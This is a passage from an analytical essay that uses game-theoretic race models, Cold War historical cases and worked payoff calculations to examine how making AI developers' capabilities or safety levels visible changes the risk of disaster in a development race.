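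Weak teams, however, take more care unless enmity is at its maximum, because their precautions now matter even if they lose. Teams of moderately high capability become the most reckless, and overall risk still rises because these teams are more likely to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that policymakers in such a race should focus more on highly capable developers, for example by sharing safety knowledge with the leader.

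A reckless second team did no direct harm in the original race with public capabilities, but here its tests can cause a disaster even if the leader stays ahead.

### What the historical cases measure

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with four cases, arranged by whether capabilities were public and how far the laggard trailed a capable leader. They read each case as showing how much risk the laggard took.

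| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Private capabilities | South Africa's bomb: low risk | Missile race of the 1950s: high risk |
| Public capabilities | Space Race after Sputnik: high risk | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

Sputnik fits the model best, though it is better evidence about speed than about safety.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the Cold War missile race to show the danger of secrecy. In October 1957 the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of them as early as 1959. By 1961, when the United States learned that its estimates were wrong, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The researchers argue that the Americans raced because they believed they were behind, and that credible information about Soviet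 capabilities might have prevented the race.

The timing does not support this very well. The American arsenal grew from 40 missiles in 1961 to more than 1,000 in 1965, so most of the build-up came after the mistake was discovered. The model is also about how carefully a state develops a new technology, not how many missiles it has. The paper distinguishes races for new technologies from competitions to accumulate existing weapons, and much of this case is the second kind. Finally, the model does not allow for bluffing, because each team's information is fixed in advance and accurate, though it may be incomplete.

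The account of Soviet behaviour also changed between versions. In an August 2023 draft, Emery-Xu and colleagues wrote that Soviet leaders knew they were ahead and therefore developed their missiles more slowly. The published article presents Soviet boasts as an attempt to make the United States give up the race. The model can fit either account, so the case provides only limited support for it.

South Africa ran a secret nuclear programme from 1971, assembled its first weapon in 1979 and had built five more by 1990. According to the article, secrecy kept rivals from responding with programmes of their own. This is evidence that hidden capabilities can prevent a race from starting, but it is not much evidence about precautions during a race. Placing the case under "small gap" is also odd, because the capable leaders in it are the two superpowers, whose arsenals were far ahead of South Africa's.

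Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries such as Argentina and Brazil do not try to catch up with nuclear powers whose stockpiles are public knowledge. Knowing the size of the gap may have discouraged them. But the treaty also offers access to peaceful nuclear technology, and a country that raced would risk strong international retaliation. Either could explain their restraint, even if knowing the size of the gap had no effect.

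The article's example of decisiveness is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk enough for the United States to forecast accurately when it would have a bomb. Spending rose to 0.4% of US GDP by 1944, and scientists who had published their results on fission began to conceal them. Both changes show that the race had intensified. The only direct evidence about precautions is the decision to go ahead with the Trinity test despite Teller's fears, and one decision is not enough to distinguish the effect of decisiveness from that of the war.

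### When catching up makes a laggard more careful

In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, close races are the more dangerous ones when capabilities are public. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that the opposite can be true when states also choose when to deploy a technology. In their model, two states always know each other's level of technical knowledge, which ranges from 1 to 3. Each state can deploy the technology immediately or wait, and it may advance a level while it waits. Deploying the most powerful version it can build is riskier than deploying a weaker version it understands better. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can deploy it without risk.

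The comparison is between a race in which one state is at level 2 and the other at level 1, and a race in which both are at level 2. Under certain conditions on the deployment risks and the rate of progress, Stafford and colleagues obtain three outcomes:

- If enmity is low enough, or the simpler technology is unlikely to win, both states wait for level 3 and there is no risk in either race.
- In an intermediate range, the laggard waits because deploying its only version would be too dangerous. Once it catches up, both states deploy a moderately safe version, so the tied race is riskier.
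- If enmity is high and the simpler technology has a good chance of winning, the laggard gambles on it immediately. The race then becomes safer if the laggard catches up.

A short calculation gives the boundary of the first case. If two tied states both wait, each has an even chance of losing, so its expected loss is *e*/2. Suppose a state could instead deploy a cautious version, which has a probability *p* of ending the race and a probability δ of causing a disaster. Deploying it would reduce the expected loss from the race by *pe*/2 but add an expected loss of δ from disaster, so the state waits as long as *pe* is no more than 2δ. If δ is 1% and *p* is 13%, waiting is better up to an enmity of about 0.15.

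In one illustration, the laggard's only version carries an 11% risk of disaster at each attempt. After catching up, the same state can build something equally capable with a risk of 1%. Catching up therefore narrows the gap and also gives the state a safer way to compete. In the basic race model, moving closer to the leader brings no such safety knowledge, which is one reason the two models can give different results for close races.

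Stafford and colleagues' model treats knowledge levels as always public, so they do not compare public capabilities with private ones. They do, however, discuss a world in which great powers can no longer keep secrets. Two hostile powers at the same level might then take less risk than if one were behind, but openness could also turn incapable laggards into capable ones. The second effect requires laggards to acquire the leader's technology, not just learn how far ahead the leader is.

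Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a result closer to that of Emery-Xu and colleagues. In their model, two states choose between pausing and racing towards superintelligence, with a 15% chance of catastrophe if they race. When the states are nearly level, both race unless they consider a catastrophe bad enough. More uncertainty about the technology makes pausing rational in more cases, because neither state can count on winning. With some gaps between the states, the frontrunner pauses while the laggard races.

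### What visible safety would have to reverse

Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that openness about capabilities is most useful early in a technology's development, when progress is uncertain, and that secrecy becomes safer in the final stages or in a well-established field. A disclosure rule that lowers risk at first could therefore raise it later. Their model does not represent this change, because *m* is constant and both teams know its value. Developers who believe the race has become decisive will cut safety even if it has not, so the paper warns against unfounded hype about rapid and certain progress.

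In their summary, Emery-Xu and colleagues also argue against the original model by pointing out that leading AI labs regularly publish capability results but still invest significantly in safety. However, the original model predicts some precautions whenever the leader is ahead, and real labs also answer to customers and governments, so their behaviour does not show how decisive the race is.

Whether safety transparency reverses the effect of capability transparency depends on the race. Revealing capabilities makes a decisive race more dangerous when enmity is high and the capability range is wide, so safety transparency would reverse that effect if it made the race safer. If luck matters more, revealing capabilities may already make the race safer, and safety transparency could add to that benefit or undo it.

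## What changes when a rival's safety choice is visible

The simplest way to add safety transparency to the original race is to let one team set its safety level first and show it to the other. Game theorists call this a leader–follower or Stackelberg game, after von Stackelberg's model of two firms in one market. *Computation of Stackelberg Equilibria of Finite Sequential Games* (2015) describes a model in which one firm announces how much it will sell, and the other sees the announcement before deciding how much to produce. The first firm anticipates this response when making its choice.

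### Race models with a visible commitment

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed, which raises their chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays their arrival. According to the University of Chicago's summary of the paper, *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, if one company can convincingly commit to more safety and a slower pace, its competitors should slow down too. This makes the race safer and may leave every firm better off. The paper's abstract makes a weaker claim, listing commitment devices among several policies that can improve welfare "in some environments".

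In Gan's model, each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on capability research, and the visible precaution is a slower pace. A lab that survives the race has a business worth *B*, and the winner also gets a prize worth Π. If one of several equally placed labs slows down slightly, its rivals slow down too only if Π/*B* is greater than *N*(*N* − 2), where *N* is the number of labs. If the ratio is smaller, they speed up. With two labs, one always slows down when the other does. For rivals to slow down in a race of three labs, the prize must be worth more than three times the business, and with four labs, more than eight times.

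The number of labs matters because restraint by one lab improves the others' odds of winning. Better odds make extra speed more attractive to a lab with poor odds, but less attractive to one that is already likely to win. If the prize is worth three times the business, the incentive for speed is strongest for a lab with a one-in-three chance, which is the chance each of three equal labs has. Slight restraint by one of them therefore leaves the others' pace unchanged. But if that lab drops far behind, the other two each have a nearly even chance, so their incentive weakens and they slow down.

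In Gan's illustrative calibration, three racing labs each spend half of their computing power on capability research, and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. If one lab visibly commits to cutting its share to 0.06%, the level that would be best for the three labs jointly, its rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35% and the probability falls to 57%. If all three adopted the lower share, the probability would fall to 6%, so one lab's visible commitment achieves about a quarter of the reduction that a common rule would.

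Neither model uses the payoffs of *Racing to the Precipice*, so neither directly shows whether visible safety would reverse the effect of visible capabilities in that paper's model. The calculations below do use those payoffs, but they are new and do not come from a published paper.

### One team sets its safety first

Suppose Team A sets a safety level that it cannot later change, and Team B sees this level before choosing its own. Neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. Enmity (*e*) and the capability range (µ) are both 1. If the teams chose without seeing each other's levels, each would choose a level of 0.5, and the disaster risk would be 0.50. Each would have an even chance of winning and, if it won, an even chance of avoiding disaster, for an expected payoff of 0.25.

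To see how B responds, suppose first that A takes full precautions, a safety level of 1, and B chooses *s*. B's lower safety gives it a head start of 1 − *s*, so A wins only if its capability exceeds B's by more than that. For two independent random numbers between 0 and 1, the chance that the first exceeds the second by more than *d* is (1 − *d*)²/2. A therefore wins with probability *s*²/2 and B with probability 1 − *s*²/2. At an enmity of 1, B gets nothing if it loses, so its expected payoff is

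*s* × (1 − *s*²/2) = *s* − *s*³/2

This payoff grows at the rate 1 − 3*s*²/2, which falls to zero when *s* is √(2/3), or about 0.82. At that level, B wins two races in three and has an expected payoff of 0.54.

| B's safety, if A chooses 1 | B's chance of winning | B's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 0.25 | 97% | 0.24 |
| 0.50 | 88% | 0.44 |
| 0.82 | 67% | 0.54 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 |

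A could also choose less than full precautions. If it chooses a level *a* of 0.5 or less, B's best reply is (1 + *a*)/3. If *a* is higher, B's best reply is (√((1 − *a*)² + 6) − 2(1 − *a*))/3. The next table applies these formulas.

| A's safety | B's best reply | A's expected payoff | B's expected payoff | Disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.69 |
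| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.12 |

A's payoff keeps rising as it takes more precautions, up to the maximum of 1, so A chooses 1 and B responds with 0.82. A disaster can now happen only if B wins (probability 2/3) and then fails (probability about 0.18), so the disaster risk is about 0.12, roughly a quarter of what it was when neither team could see the other's choice.

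Most of this reduction comes from B's response. If A took full precautions but B stayed at 0.5, B would win seven races in eight and the risk would fall only to 0.44. A's payoff would halve, from 0.25 to 0.125. A therefore benefits from caution only if B can see it, in which case A's payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.33.

For transparency to change the risk, A also has to know in advance that B will see its choice. Suppose A chooses 0.5, believing its level is secret, and a leak then reveals it to B. B expected 0.5 anyway, so its best reply is still 0.5 and the risk stays at 0.50. B correctly anticipates A's level whether or not A expects it to be seen, so transparency works in this game by giving A a reason to choose differently.

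### Why caution leads to caution

B's best reply rises with A's safety level throughout the table. Choices with this property, where an increase by one team makes the other want to increase too, are called strategic complements. If an increase makes the other team want to decrease, the choices are strategic substitutes. Both terms come from *Multimarket Oligopoly* (Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer, 1985), an article on how firms respond to each other's decisions.

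The race has several sources of complementarity, meaning reasons for B to be more careful when A is. When A becomes more careful, its score falls and B becomes more likely to win. B's precautions affect the outcome only if B wins, so they now matter more often. If enmity is below 1, B also minds losing less, because a victory by A is now more likely to be safe.

Extra caution by A also changes how close the scores are likely to be. If B is less careful than A, it moves their expected scores further apart, so a small cut in B's safety is less likely to change the winner. If B is more careful than A, it brings the expected scores closer and makes cutting safety more tempting for B, but the other effects are stronger. With two teams and unknown capabilities, safety levels are therefore complements at every capability range and every enmity above 0 and up to 1, as long as B is not already at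 full safety.

The same logic applies to cuts in safety. In the table, B would fall to 0.33 if the first mover took no precautions. Askell and colleagues likewise expect one company's cuts to prompt cuts by its competitors.

Emery-Xu and colleagues obtain a related result in a model where states differ in how much they mind a disaster. They assume that democracies mind more than autocracies, and find that a democracy chooses a lower safety level against an autocracy than against another democracy. The democracy does not observe its rival's safety level, but it infers from the rival's type of government that the level will be low, and this is enough to make it lower its own.

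Some evidence suggests that people also respond to each other in this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, the opponent's previous action was the strongest behavioural predictor of whether a participant chose Unsafe. These analyses were exploratory, and because the game was repeated, participants may have been retaliating or trying to influence later rounds, motives that are absent in a single race.

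### The general rule

For complementarity to make visible safety beneficial, the first mover must want its rival to be careful. It does in the race, because a more careful rival has a lower score and so is easier to beat. When enmity is below 1, a more careful rival is also less dangerous if it wins.

These two conditions are enough to give A a reason to raise its safety level when B can see its choice. When neither team can see the other's choice, A's level is already its best choice against B's, so raising it very slightly barely reduces A's payoff directly. But if B can see the change, B also becomes a little more careful, which benefits A. Lowering its level would leave A worse off than in the original outcome, because A would move away from its best choice and also face a less careful rival.

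The four possible combinations are:

| | Each team gains from the other's caution | Each team loses from the other's caution |
|---|---|---|
| **Complements** | Both become more careful | Both become less careful |
| **Substitutes** | First mover becomes less careful, second more | First mover becomes more careful, second less |

Two of these cases occur in ordinary markets, where firms choose output or price instead of caution. Suppose two firms choose how much to produce, have no costs and face a price of 1 minus their total output. When one produces more, the other loses profit and responds by producing less. If they choose without seeing each other's output, each produces 1/3 and earns 1/9. If one commits first and the other sees its output before choosing, the first produces 1/2 and its profit rises to 1/8, while the second produces 1/4 and its profit falls to 1/16.

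Firms that compete on price are closer to the teams in the safety race. Each gains when the other charges more, and in standard models each responds to a higher price by raising its own. A firm that announces its price first therefore sets it higher than it otherwise would, and its rival also raises its price but charges slightly less.

Economists have found similar reversals when firms share information about their circumstances. Vives (1984), in *Duopoly Information Equilibrium*, studied two firms that each have private information about uncertain demand. When customers can substitute one firm's product for the other's, the firms prefer to keep the information private if they compete on quantity and to share it if they compete on price. Raith (1996), in *A General Model of Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, traced the apparently conflicting results in this literature to a few factors, including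 whether the firms' choices are complements or substitutes and whether the firms are uncertain about the same thing. Information about demand is more like information about capability than about safety, because the firms don't choose demand. The parallel therefore supports only the narrower point that the effect of transparency depends on how competitors respond to each other.

### Overtaking a visibly cautious team

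A rival can exploit visible caution. In the example, B does this by choosing less safety than A, and it wins two thirds of the races instead of half. But B is still much more careful than it would be without visibility.

B has no reason to undercut A's safety by more than 0.18, because winning is worth less with a dangerous AI. Lowering its safety by 0.18 raises B's chance of winning from 50% to 67%. Lowering it to 0.5 would raise that chance to 88%, but B's expected payoff would be lower because half of its wins would end in disaster. The objection would be stronger if B were not harmed by the disasters it caused, or did not believe that its precautions reduced them.

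The size of the benefit depends on enmity and the capability range. In the next table, "hidden" means the teams choose without seeing each other's safety levels, and "visible" means B sees A's safety level before choosing its own.

| Enmity *e* | Range µ | Both teams' safety, hidden | A's safety, visible | B's safety, visible | Risk, hidden | Risk, visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
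| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.06 |

Visible safety lowers the risk in every row, but at an enmity of 1 the reduction is small when the capability range is very narrow. B could then win almost every race with a small cut in safety, which keeps A from being much more careful than B. For ranges below about 0.81, A chooses 1.23µ and B chooses 0.97µ, compared with 0.5µ each when choices are hidden. The winner's average safety roughly doubles but stays low, because it was very low when choices were hidden.

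The result changes sharply when enmity falls from 1 to 0.9. At µ = 0.1, A takes full precautions even though B will win 99% of the time. A values B's safe victory at only 0.1, but prefers that to a race in which both teams take hardly any precautions. A's expected payoff rises from 0.03 to 0.10, and B's from 0.03 to 0.91.

In this case, visibility lets A concede the race while keeping the winner careful. A company or state might refuse to concede even when that is the best choice in the model, for example because its leaders care about winning for its own sake or expect the rival to abuse its power. A higher enmity could represent such fears, and at an enmity of 1 conceding no longer makes sense.

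Overtaking is a greater danger when the cautious developer stops capability work altogether. A companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), considers a leader that unilaterally pauses its capability work and continues its safety research. In the calibration, the follower starts six months behind, and the leader can pause for about 12 months before being overtaken. That figure is mostly an assumption, because the calibration includes a target of 12 months for the follower to catch up. Even so, a real leader can use up its lead over time, which the one-shot race in the example leaves out because A chooses only once.

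### Why each team wants the other to go first

Both teams do better when A's choice is visible. But B gains more, with a payoff of 0.54 compared with A's 0.33, because it can be slightly less careful than A and still benefit from A's caution. Each team therefore prefers the other to commit first.

This is the opposite of the game of chicken, where the driver who visibly commits first gets the better result, and of the output example, where the firm that announces first earns twice as much as its rival. Developers in the safety race have a reason to wait for someone else to commit first, even though committing first themselves would be better than no one visibly committing.

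A small extension of the model shows how harmful waiting could be. Suppose each team must decide whether to set its safety early or late, without knowing the other's decision. A team sees its rival's safety choice before making its own only if it goes late and the rival goes early.

| | B early | B late |
|---|---|---|
| A early | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.33, 0.54 |
| A late | 0.54, 0.33 | 0.25, 0.25 |

This game has two equilibria in which one team goes early and the other late, but each team prefers a different one. If they can't settle on one, they might play a third equilibrium, in which both choose at random and each goes early with a probability of about 22%. Going early and going late then have the same expected payoff, about 0.31. One team ends up visibly ahead of the other only about 34% of the time, and the average disaster risk is 0.37, which is lower than 0.50 but well above 0.12.

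An outside rule could remove the uncertainty by deciding who discloses first. A regulator might, for example, require one developer to publish its safety plan before its rivals finalise theirs. That developer would be better off than with no rule, but it would still have reason to argue that a rival should go first. The model provides no fair way to choose, since the teams are identical before anyone learns their capabilities.

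### When free-riding changes the response

If one developer's precautions also protect its rivals, the rivals may respond by taking fewer precautions themselves. This free-riding can turn safety levels from complements into substitutes.

In some published models, one company can see another's safety choice before making its own, but the companies work on the same product rather than compete in a race. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy 2026), a company that provides a language model chooses how much to spend on safety training, and the firms that use the model then add their own. Each firm's costs depend on the total amount of effective training. When the provider does more, the firms need to add less, though total safety does not fall. Tsoy's model covers lower-impact failures such as toxic output or bad advice, not catastrophes.

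The response is more harmful in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025). A general-purpose developer first builds a model with some level of safety. A specialist then improves it for a particular use, and the two share revenue that grows with the final level of safety. A minimum standard that applies only to the specialist can make the final product less safe.

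Suppose, for example, that each unit of safety in the final product brings in revenue of 4, which the developer and the specialist split equally, and that each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each adds 1, the product reaches a safety level of 2, and each company earns 3. Now suppose a rule requires the specialist to deliver a safety level of at least 1.6. The developer can add nothing and leave the specialist to reach 1.6 alone. The developer then earns 3.2, the specialist earns only 0.64, and the product's safety level falls from 2 to 1.6.

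Here the developer goes first, gains from the specialist's caution and knows the specialist will make up for what it leaves out. Together, these conditions make the first mover less careful. Laufer and colleagues find that suitable standards for both companies can prevent this and leave both better off. In the example, if the developer must reach at least 1.2 and the specialist at least 2.4, each adds 1.2 and earns 3.36.

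A race can have the same problem if the loser's precautions also affect the risk, as in the version by Emery-Xu and colleagues that gives the winner's safety level a weight of γ. Suppose that both levels count equally (γ = 0.5) and that enmity and the capability range are again 1. When choices are hidden, each team chooses 0.25 and the risk is 0.75. The next table gives B's best reply if B can see A's choice first.

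| A's safety | B's best reply | A's expected payoff | Disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.136 | 0.80 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.75 |
| 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.136 | 0.59 |

When A's safety level, *a*, is below 0.25, the two firms' levels are substitutes. B's best reply is (1 − *a*)/3, so B becomes more careful as A becomes less careful. A can therefore cut its safety to 0.11 and rely on B to raise its own, which increases the disaster risk to 0.80. Above 0.25, the levels are still complements, so A can raise its safety to 0.5 and lead B to raise its own too, which lowers the risk to 0.59. Both options give A exactly the same payoff, so visible safety could help or harm.

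The change occurs because A's precautions now also make B's victory safer. Winning is worth more to B when A is careful, so B is more tempted to cut corners. With equal weights, this exactly offsets B's stronger reason to be careful when it is more likely to win, as its own precautions then matter more often. B's response then depends only on how far apart the scores are likely to be. A large safety gap in either direction makes a close finish less likely, so B gains less from slightly reducing its precautions.

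The danger shrinks quickly as the winner's precautions become more important. At γ = 0.6, A does clearly better by raising its safety to about 0.67, and B responds by choosing about 0.45. When choices are hidden, each team chooses 0.3. Making A's choice visible therefore lowers the disaster risk from 0.70 to 0.45.

Labs that share a danger do not always free-ride on a rival's safety. In Gan's model, the labs share the risk of a catastrophe, but when one lab becomes safer, the others' chances of survival improve by the same proportion whatever they do. This leaves their own trade-off between speed and safety unchanged, so any response comes from the change in their odds of winning the prize.

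## When safety and capability are both visible

In the example where B sees A's safety level before choosing its own, neither team knows its own capability, so B can't infer A's capability from A's precautions. Real companies know roughly how capable their systems are. A company that knows it is ahead can take more precautions with less risk of losing the race, and a rival that sees those precautions may infer the company's capability. A rule that requires developers to disclose only their safety could therefore reveal their capability too.

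### Reading capability from safety

When each team knows only its own capability, Armstrong and colleagues find that it chooses a safety level equal to its capability divided by *en* − *e* + 1. An observer who knows this rule can turn it round:

capability = safety level × (*en* − *e* + 1)

With two teams and an enmity of 1, the multiplier is 2, so an observer who sees a safety level of 0.3 can infer a capability of 0.6. The inference is exact for any team that takes less than full precautions. Teams with a capability of 2 or more all choose a safety level of 1, so from full precautions the observer can infer only that the capability is at least 2.

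Outsiders can make a similar inference when the teams already know each other's capabilities. The leader then chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, so a regulator who knows the enmity *e* can calculate the lead Δ from that level. This inference is impossible only if the teams don't know their own capabilities, because then they all choose the same safety level.

A rival has good reason to make the inference, since it needs to know both a team's safety level and its capability to work out the score it has to beat. At a safety level of 0.45, a team of capability 0.9 has a score of 0.45, but a team of capability 0.5 has a score of only 0.05. Many other contests don't have this complication. Ludwig (2011), in *Contests*, studied two players who exert effort to win a prize, where the second player may see the first player's effort before choosing its own. The chance of winning depends only on the two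 players' efforts, so the second player can respond without knowing how able the first one is.

Arms inspectors face a related problem. Coe and Vaynman argue that the main obstacle to arms control is monitoring, which has to show that a state is complying without revealing so much that it threatens the state's security. An article in War on the Rocks applies their argument to verifying AI agreements. It also warns that the comparison is limited, because some arms agreements rest partly on both sides accepting parity, and a race that might give the winner a lasting monopoly may offer no such basis for restraint. Coe and Vaynman are also concerned with a different harm, the exposure of weaknesses that an enemy could exploit. In the race model, the danger is that a rival learns how much safety it must give up to win.

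### Why a watched team would change its safety

The rule that B inverts is an equilibrium only if B cannot see A's choice. Suppose A follows it anyway, with enmity and the capability range both at 1. At a capability of 0.9, A chooses a safety level of 0.45 and gets a score of 0.45. If B, with a capability of 0.6, could not see A's choice, it would choose 0.3 and lose. Because it can work out A's score, it instead sets its safety just below 0.15 and wins, which raises the risk of disaster from 0.55 to 0.85. Averaged over all capabilities, A would win only a quarter of its races, and its expected payoff would fall from 0.17 to 0.08.

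A can do much better by taking slightly fewer precautions than the rule requires. If it sets its precautions at 0.44, B infers that A has a capability of 0.88 and a score of 0.44, and aims for a score just above 0.44. A's real score is 0.46, so B falls short. A wins whatever B's capability is, whereas it would have won only 45% of the time by following the rule.

The same trick works against any rule that lets B calculate A's exact capability. A can always imitate a slightly weaker team, at almost no loss to itself, and beat every rival that has cut its safety by just enough to overtake that weaker team. So no such rule can be an equilibrium when the team with the higher score is certain to win.

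To find out what A would do instead, one has to solve the race again as a signalling game (Kreps and Sobel's 1994 handbook chapter, *Signalling*, covers these games). One player knows something that the other doesn't, the other draws conclusions from what the first player does, and the first player takes those conclusions into account when it acts. In equilibrium, A's safety level must be its best choice given what B will infer, and B's inferences must be correct given how A chooses.

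Economists have found the same difficulty in two-round contests, where players learn from the first round how strong their opponents are. *The Role of Information Revelation in Elimination Contests* (Zhang and Wang, 2009) shows that if the organiser reveals everything about the first round, no symmetric equilibrium exists in which players' behaviour fully reveals their strength. *Two-Stage Contests with Private Information* (Kubitz, 2023) finds that strong contestants want to look weak and weak ones want to look strong, so some contestants of different ability produce the same output in the first round. *Simultaneous Signaling in Elimination Contests* (Zhang, 2008) describes another elimination contest, in which strong contestants bluff and weak ones hold back.

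These contests have different payoffs from the AI race, and their results differ, which suggests that the direction of the distortion depends on the details of the contest. In the race, a strong team has a clear reason to look slightly weaker than it is. A weak team has less to gain from looking strong, because it would have to take more precautions. These would lower its real score, so even a rival that thought it was beaten might win by accident.

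A could also hide its capability completely by taking full precautions however strong it is. A new calculation with the original payoffs shows that whether this is an equilibrium depends on enmity. Suppose first that enmity and the capability range are both 1, and that B knows its own capability, *y*. B's best reply to full precautions is a safety level of (1 + *y*)/2, and an A with a capability below 0.5 then never wins. Such a team would do better with a safety level of half its capability. At a capability of 0.4, for example, it would have a score of 0.2 and would beat every rival with a capability below 0.2, even one that took no precautions. Weak teams would therefore abandon full safety, and their lower safety levels would reveal something about their capability.

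The answer changes if enmity and the capability range are both 1/2. If A takes full precautions, B replies with a safety level of 0.75 + *y*/2, and even the weakest A has an expected payoff of 0.44 because it benefits from B's fairly safe victories. A can get at most 0.40 from a lower safety level if B takes any such level as a sign that A is as strong as possible. Full precautions at every capability are therefore an equilibrium, though perhaps not the only one. The disaster risk is then 0.08, compared with 0.78 if the teams know their own capabilities but cannot see each other's safety. Visible safety can thus make the race much safer even when developers know their own strength, provided they have some stake in a rival's safe victory.

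A team may choose to reveal its capability even if its safety level doesn't. In *Voluntary Disclosure in Asymmetric Contests*, Ewerhart and Lareida study players who can prove how strong they are. They find that all private information comes out in contests with a clear favourite and a clear underdog. The weakest underdog reveals itself so that the favourite will relax, and the strongest favourite reveals itself to discourage the underdog. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave voluntary disclosure in technology races to future research.

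### When capabilities are already known

Suppose both teams know that A leads B by Δ, and that this lead is smaller than the enmity *e*. If neither team can see the other's safety level, A chooses Δ/*e*. With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.1, A's safety level is 0.2 and the disaster risk is 0.8. The results below for visible safety levels are also new calculations. As before, the stronger team wins a tie.

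If B has to fix its safety level first, it cannot win, because A can see that level, take precautions greater by Δ and still win the tie. B's choice affects only how careful A can be and still win. As long as enmity is below 1, B is better off if A's victory is safe, so B chooses a level of at least 0.9, A takes full precautions, and the disaster risk is zero. When choices were hidden, A had to keep its own safety low in case B took few precautions, but here A can see that B has committed to a high level.

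This result is fragile when enmity is close to 1. At an enmity of 0.99, A's fully safe victory is worth only 0.01 to B, and a small motive outside the model, such as pride or spite, could outweigh it. Also, if luck sometimes let the weaker team win despite a lower score, B would give up a chance of winning by being careful.

If A has to choose its safety level first, it can pick Δ/*e*, the highest level at which B would still rather lose than overtake it. A then wins and has an expected payoff of 0.2. Alternatively, A can take full precautions and let B win. B can then overtake by lowering its safety level to just below 1 − Δ, or 0.9, so its victory is fairly safe and worth (1 − *e*)(1 − Δ) = 0.45 to A. A therefore prefers to concede, and the disaster risk is 0.1.

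| Visibility of safety | A's safety | B's safety | Winner | A's expected payoff | B's expected payoff | Disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | 0.2 | 0.1 | A | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.8 |
| A goes first | 1 | 0.9 | B | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.1 |
| B goes first | 1 | 0.9 or more | A | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |

Both teams do better in either visible version than in the hidden one, but each would prefer the other to go first. Studies of other contests differ on whether moving early or late is better. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) finds that earlier movers get higher payoffs when the players are equally strong and have no private information. Wu and Zhu find that when players do have private information, later movers do better, so everyone chooses to move in the last period. If developers in the race did the same, they would all choose at once and lose the benefit of seeing each other's safety.

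A concedes only if its lead is small enough:

Δ < *e*(1 − *e*)/(1 + *e*(1 − *e*))

At an enmity of 0.5, the threshold is a lead of 0.2. Just below it, A concedes and the risk is about 0.2. Just above it, A competes with a safety level of about 0.4, and the risk triples to 0.6. Above the threshold, A chooses the same safety level as when choices are hidden, so making its choice visible has no effect. For example, teams with capabilities 0.9 and 0.6 have a lead of 0.3. At an enmity of 0.4, the threshold is about 0.19, so A keeps its safety level of 0.75.

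In the calculation above, A concedes only if B is close behind, and it takes full precautions knowing that it will lose. Roussel and colleagues find a similar outcome for some gaps, in which the frontrunner pauses while the laggard races, but their frontrunner pauses because it fears a catastrophe and is likely to win anyway. Their laggard races for a small chance of overtaking.

A's concession also requires that neither team can change its safety level after choosing it. Otherwise, once B had settled just below 0.9, A would want to cut its own level slightly to win back the race and raise its payoff from 0.45 to almost 1. If only A could revise its level, B would in effect be going first, and the risk would fall to about zero. If both could keep revising, each might answer the other's small cuts until safety fell back to the level of the hidden race.

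### Average risk in the four cases

The next table shows the disaster risk for two teams, averaged over all the capabilities they might have. In the rows without visible capability, the teams know neither their own capability nor each other's. "Safety" means that one team sees the other's safety level before choosing its own. In the last row, the stronger team chooses first.

| What is visible | *e* = 1, µ = 1 | *e* = 1/2, µ = 1/2 |
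|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Capability only | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Safety only | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Capability and safety | 0.67 | 0.20 |

In the right-hand column, visible safety more than offsets the harm done by visible capability. Making capabilities visible raises the risk from 0.50 to 0.67, and making the leader's safety visible as well lowers it to 0.20. The leader concedes when its lead is below 0.2, which happens in 64% of races. The other races, in which the leader either competes as before or is far enough ahead to take full precautions, account for about 0.14 of the total risk of 0.20. The risk would be zero if the weaker team went first, and about 0.10 if a coin toss decided the order.

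Revealing capabilities is harmful even when safety is visible. It raises the risk from 0.06 to 0.20 in the right column and from 0.12 to 0.67 in the left. At an enmity of 1, it cancels the whole benefit of visible safety.

If A moves first and chooses caution when nobody knows any capabilities, B undercuts A only slightly, and A still wins a third of the races. That chance makes caution worthwhile for A even at the maximum enmity of 1. Once capabilities are known, B can calculate exactly what it needs to win, so A will certainly be overtaken if it chooses a safety level above its own lead, Δ. A then benefits only if B wins safely, which is worth nothing to A at an enmity of 1. A therefore has no reason to go above Δ, the level it would have chosen if its safety were hidden.

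If the weaker team, B, moves first under full enmity, the risk could be anything from zero to 1 − Δ. B gets nothing whether A's victory is safe or not, so it has no reason to prefer any safety level over another.

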